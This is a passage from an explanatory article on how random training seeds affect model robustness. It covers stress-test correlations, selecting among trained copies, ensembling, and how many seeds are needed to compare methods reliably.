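| Large network | 71, 61 | 71, 59 | 69, 61 | 69, 59 |

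The correlation between blur and snow scores is exactly zero within each design but 0.993 across all twelve models. The three designs' average scores have a variance of 150 on each test and rise together, while differences between copies of the same design add a variance of only 1, so the pooled correlation is 150/(150 + 1). Even if the two scores were perfectly negatively correlated within each design, the pooled correlation would be (150 − 1)/(150 + 1), or 0.987.

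The R² between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 0.996 across the 219 varied models, but below 0.01 across Jordan's thousand copies of one network. R² is so much lower for the copies mainly because they all have almost the same accuracy, and partly because their ImageNet scores differ mostly by chance.

A line that fits very well across designs can also leave large differences between seeds unexplained. If the models' accuracies on foggy pictures have a standard deviation of 15 points and the line explains 99% of the variance, the remaining 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about twice the seed spread of ResNet-50 on motion blur. The van company could therefore reasonably use blur to compare a small network with a large one, but learn nothing from it about which of fifty copies to install.

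### Language models trained several times

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that some starting weights were good for several language tasks. It reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs on four tasks. Each task had two possible answers, so the added classifier could start from the same random weights on all four. One set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. But the researchers picked out this example after seeing the results, and each task required its own fine-tuned model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found no such pattern among its five seeds.

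Models that generate text can attempt many tasks without separate fine-tuning, so researchers can follow one copy across them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how stable pretraining is. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Most runs developed in much the same way, but in two runs of the largest model the training loss spiked and accuracy fell.

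The paper does not report how the seeds rank on different tasks, but one of its statistics allows an estimate. Van der Wal and colleagues took final accuracy on four tasks: two sets of science questions, one of practical reasoning about objects, and one that asks for the last word of a passage. They describe rescaling accuracy across the ten seeds to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then give the variance V of each seed's average over the tasks. If they rescaled each task separately before averaging, then

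V = (1 + 3r̄)/4, so r̄ = (4V − 1)/3,

where r̄ is the average correlation over the six pairs of tasks.

| Model size (weights) | V | Estimated average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If the tasks were unrelated, V would be about 0.25, and with ten seeds it would rarely exceed 0.45. Copies that did well on one task therefore tended to do well on the others at every size. This is some of the strongest evidence that certain seeds do well across tests.

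The 0.97 probably reflects differences in overall quality rather than underspecification. The two failed runs could account for nearly all of it, and a study of underspecification would exclude them. The smaller models lost accuracy late in training, and if some runs lost more than others, their scores on all four tasks would fall together. The tasks also measure general ability, so they don't show whether copies that are equally good on ordinary text rank the same way under different shifts.

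Most of a bad run's shortfall can also come from one task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three seeds. They tested it on mathematics, common sense and logic.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
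| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not give separate mathematics and common-sense scores for each seed. If their overall average weights the three subjects equally, the average across these two was 86.2 for seed 42, 85.3 for seed 43 and 87.6 for the third seed. Seed 43 was then only slightly worse than the others outside logic, and logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between its overall average and seed 42's.

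Even within logic, changing the seed can affect one kind of answer far more than the others. In one comparison, the share of true statements that the model labelled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and undecidable statements did not change.

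## What happens when people choose among the copies

A developer who has trained several copies of a model usually has to pick one. Researchers can also use this kind of choice to find out whether a seed that does well on one test does well on others. They choose a copy by its score on one test, then measure it on a second. Few experiments do this with seeds alone, since most also choose among training settings or stopping times.

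### What a choice should gain

The rule given for the van company leads to a general formula. If two tests A and B correlate at r, a copy that is z standard deviations above average on A should be about r × z standard deviations above average on B. The best of n copies on A is typically m standard deviations above average there, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. With a seed spread of s_B on test B, this gives

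expected gain on B = r × s_B × m.

| Copies (n) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum (m) | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

For the fifty ResNet-50 copies in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the seed spread was 2.4 points on pixelated photographs and 0.8 points on low-contrast ones. The copy that does best on pixelated photographs should beat the average there by 2.25 × 2.4, or 5.4 points. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.1 (an assumed value), the same copy should beat the average on low-contrast photographs by only 0.1 × 2.25 × 0.8, or 0.18 points, and has about a 41% chance of doing worse than average on them.

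Training more copies is a poor substitute for using a more relevant test. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.1, the best of 1,000 copies on one test should be about a third of a standard deviation above average on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, the best of five copies should be more than half a standard deviation above average on the other.

### A hundred seeds for each probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an experiment in choosing among seeds. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case that of Google's Gemini. The researchers trained each of several probe designs 100 times, changing only the seed, and chose the seed with the lowest validation loss (a measure of error). They then compared its test loss with that of the seed in the middle of the validation ranking.

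Choosing the seed lowered test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Choosing the design mattered far more. With middling seeds, the best design had a test loss of 0.025 and a simple linear one had 0.064.

The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen one. Some of that gap is luck, because the seed picked using the test data may just happen to do well on those data. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the choice closer to the best seed. That would mean a higher r in the formula.

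### Choosing on part of the stress test

Zhou and colleagues tested what should be close to the ideal case, in which the developer chooses using examples from the stress test itself. They randomly split each of twelve stress sets, using 80% of the examples for choosing and 20% for the final measurement. For each of ten runs of the smaller BERT, they picked the best saved checkpoint, either by accuracy on MNLI or by accuracy on the 80%. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 20% for six of the sets.

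| Stress set | Mean, chosen on MNLI | Mean, chosen on stress set | Seed spread, chosen on MNLI | Seed spread, chosen on stress set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Antonym | 62.9 | 67.2 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Negation | 55.5 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Spelling | 77.3 | 77.4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

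The average rose on eleven of the twelve sets, by as much as seven points. The gains were largest on some of the sets where accuracy varies most, and negligible on spelling, where it varies little. But the seed spread fell on five sets and rose on seven. It tripled on word overlap, presumably because some runs contained a much better checkpoint and others did not.

Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint within each of their ten runs and kept every run, so their gains come from choosing when to stop training, not from choosing a seed. A developer could do both by also taking the best of the ten chosen checkpoints. With a spread of 2.64 points on numerical reasoning, this should add about four more points.

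These gains apply only to the stress set used to choose the checkpoint. Many of the sets come from templates, so the two parts of a split contain very similar sentences. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the checkpoints that were best at numerical reasoning were any better on word overlap. They advise against treating the improved scores as benchmark results, because models can easily overfit sets like these.

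### Choosing at another hospital

The tumour-detection experiment of Koh and colleagues is closer to a developer's real situation, because the data used to choose a model and the data used for the final test came from different hospitals. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and strength of the penalty on large weights. They chose the combination and the stopping time by accuracy, either on held-out data from the three training hospitals or on data from a fourth hospital.

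| Data used for choosing | Accuracy at training hospitals (seed spread) | Accuracy at fifth hospital (seed spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

Choosing models by their accuracy at the fourth hospital raised average accuracy at the fifth by 4.5 points and lowered it at the training hospitals by 5.5 points. With ten runs for each selection rule, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly −1 to 10 points. The gain came from choosing settings and stopping times, and each figure averages over the seeds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the copy that does best at the fourth hospital would also do well at the fifth.

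The table also shows that the oddly wide spread on familiar data described earlier appeared only when Koh and colleagues chose using data from the fourth hospital. When they chose using data from the training hospitals, the copies differed by only 0.1 points on familiar data but by 4.9 points at the fifth hospital, which is the usual sign of underspecification.

Using the fourth hospital to choose a training method would have led to a bad choice. Koh and colleagues compared standard training with three methods designed to make models more robust. Two of these, CORAL and IRM, encourage a network to process data from different hospitals in a similar way. The third, Group DRO, focuses on the training hospital with the highest error.

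| Training method | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| Standard | 84.9 | 70.3 |

Apart from the tie, the two orders are opposite. The methods are so close at the fourth hospital that their order there could be chance, but the eleven-point gap between CORAL and standard training at the fifth is too large to be chance.

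On five other WILDS datasets, choosing copies by their scores on unfamiliar data made little or no difference. The largest gain was 1.2 points, in recognising animals from new wildlife cameras. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that choosing on familiar data worked better on DomainBed, another collection of shifted datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because DomainBed has fewer kinds of data, with larger differences between them, such as those between cartoons and photographs. That fits the formula, since a copy's score on cartoons may not predict its score on photographs well.

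Even a sensible choice of settings can fail for a particular seed. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared the usual rule, choosing the settings that score best on familiar data, with two alternatives. Where an alternative picked different settings, the researchers tested both choices on unfamiliar data with the same five seeds. Which choice did better depended on the seed in 10 of 12 cases for one alternative and 11 of 14 for the other. If every comparison were a coin toss, the better choice would depend on the seed in about 11 and 13 cases, on average.

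### Averaging the copies

A developer can avoid choosing by running all the copies and averaging their predictions. When copies make different mistakes, averaging cancels many of them and makes the result less dependent on the seed. Sanchez and colleagues list five medical imaging tasks for which earlier researchers had measured how much results varied with the seed, both for single models and for averaged groups. Averaging cut this variation to between a fifth and just over half of that for single models.

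Averaging copies can help even when they don't differ in every random choice. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights, varying the starting weights, the data order or both. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of averaging, and varying the data order helped more than varying the starting weights. The paper measured error in predicting text, not performance on stress tests.

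D'Amour and colleagues doubt that averaging the copies fixes underspecification. Averaging should help on data like the training data, because every copy works well there. But on shifted data only some copies work well, and the average includes the ones that don't.

They tested this with their fifty ResNet-50 copies by averaging the predictions of groups of different sizes and comparing each group with the best single copy. Accuracy rose substantially with group size on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it also rose on the stress tests. But the more the copies varied on a test, the more of them had to be averaged to beat the best one. On pixelated photographs, even averaging all fifty did not beat the best copy.

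However, the best copy on pixelated photographs is a demanding standard. By the formula, it is about 5.4 points better than a typical copy, and a developer can find it only by testing on pixelated photographs, which averaging doesn't require. For a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect, a copy picked at random is a fairer comparison, and averaging did better than the typical copy in all the stress tests shown.

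Averaging is least useful when most copies share a fault. McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models averaged 28% accuracy on the sentences where the lexical-overlap rule fails. If 72 of the hundred models got each sentence wrong, a majority vote would be wrong on every sentence, although the best copy got 55% right.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by discarding the copies that fail a required test and averaging the rest. This still depends on having the right test, and running many copies takes more computation than running one.

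### Claims that one model is better

Seed spread also matters when researchers compare two methods and recommend the one that scores higher. In November 2025, Sanchez and colleagues simulated how much evidence such a claim needs in medical imaging. They built on a statistical model by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, which calculates the probability that the higher-scoring method is really no better. Sanchez and colleagues count a claim as doubtful if that probability is at least 5%.

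For models that outline organs or tumours, the original calculation uses the standard error

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B) / n,

where n is the number of test cases, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each method's scores across cases, and r is the correlation between the methods' scores on the same cases. Sanchez and colleagues add their variance terms for the seed, δ_A² + δ_B², with both spreads at 0.01 (one point on a 100-point scale).

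The added terms are not divided by n, so a larger test set doesn't reduce them. The table uses their typical values (s = 0.197 and r = 0.67) in the formula to give the smallest difference, in points, that would pass the 5% threshold.

| Test cases | Ignoring seeds | With a seed spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers need a difference of more than about three points to be confident that the apparent winner is better. With a one-point difference, the probability that it is no better remains about 24% however large the test set is. For image classifiers, they found that even a six-point difference is doubtful with fewer than 300 test cases.

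They estimated seed spread from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, and they expect the spread to be smaller on larger sets. The added terms also apply only when each method is trained once. Averaging ten runs per method would divide those terms by ten and reduce the 2.3 points for a very large test set to about 0.7.

Choosing among seeds can make one of two equally good methods look better. If researchers report the best of ten runs of a new method and a single run of an old one, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the new method will lead by about 1.5 points on average.

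### How many seeds, and which tests

The number of seeds needed to compare two training methods depends on the size of the difference. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × (seed spread / Δ)²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. With the spread its authors measured, about five points, a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per method, three points takes 44 and two points takes 99. For ResNet-50, a one-point gain would take 91 seeds on pixelated photographs and 11 on low-contrast ones.

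*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate the spread. This is a reasonable start, but an estimate from ten runs is so imprecise that the number of seeds needed could be half or three times the calculated number.

Adding different tests can reduce the number of seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, separates the variance that a seed causes on every map from the variance it causes on particular maps. If V is the variance across seeds of an agent's average score on k maps, then, leaving out noise from repeated attempts,

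V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / k.

The same formula works for stress tests. If all tests have the same spread and any two correlate at r, a fraction r of each test's variance is shared and the remaining 1 − r is specific to that test. BERT's language tests have an average correlation of 0.12. With that r, averaging twelve tests cuts the variance to 0.12 + 0.88/12, or 19% of a single test's variance. A comparison that needs 100 seeds on one test would need about 20 on the average of twelve, if the method improves all twelve equally.

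Averaging scores across tests also helps developers choose a copy for untested conditions. If a new test correlates at 0.12 with each of the twelve, it correlates at about 0.27 with their average. The best of a hundred copies on that average should score about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on the new test, compared with 0.3 for the best copy on a single test. An average can hide a serious failure on one test, though, so a developer should still check the copy's score on any test it has to pass.

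A small sample from the setting where the model will be used can be more useful than a large test of something else. Suppose the van company photographs some snow, and its fifty copies average 40% there with a lasting spread of one point. If all the photographs are equally hard, choosing the copy that scores best on 100 of them should gain about 0.45 points, the same as choosing on a perfectly reliable blur test that correlates at 0.2 with snow. Using 1,000 photographs should gain about 1.2 points. Teney and colleagues also suggest labelling a few examples from the new setting. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building stress tests around the needs of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks.

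The company would need to measure the chosen copy on photographs it had not used for choosing. If it chose using only 100 photographs, the winner would typically score about 11 points above average on them, and almost all of that lead would be luck.

The same rule applies when researchers find a better seed after testing. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) reports four runs of a model of nerve-cell activity. The released model had the second-best validation score but the worst score in deployment. Another run had the best score on both, but the researchers kept the released model because switching after seeing the deployment scores would have meant using the test results to choose a model.
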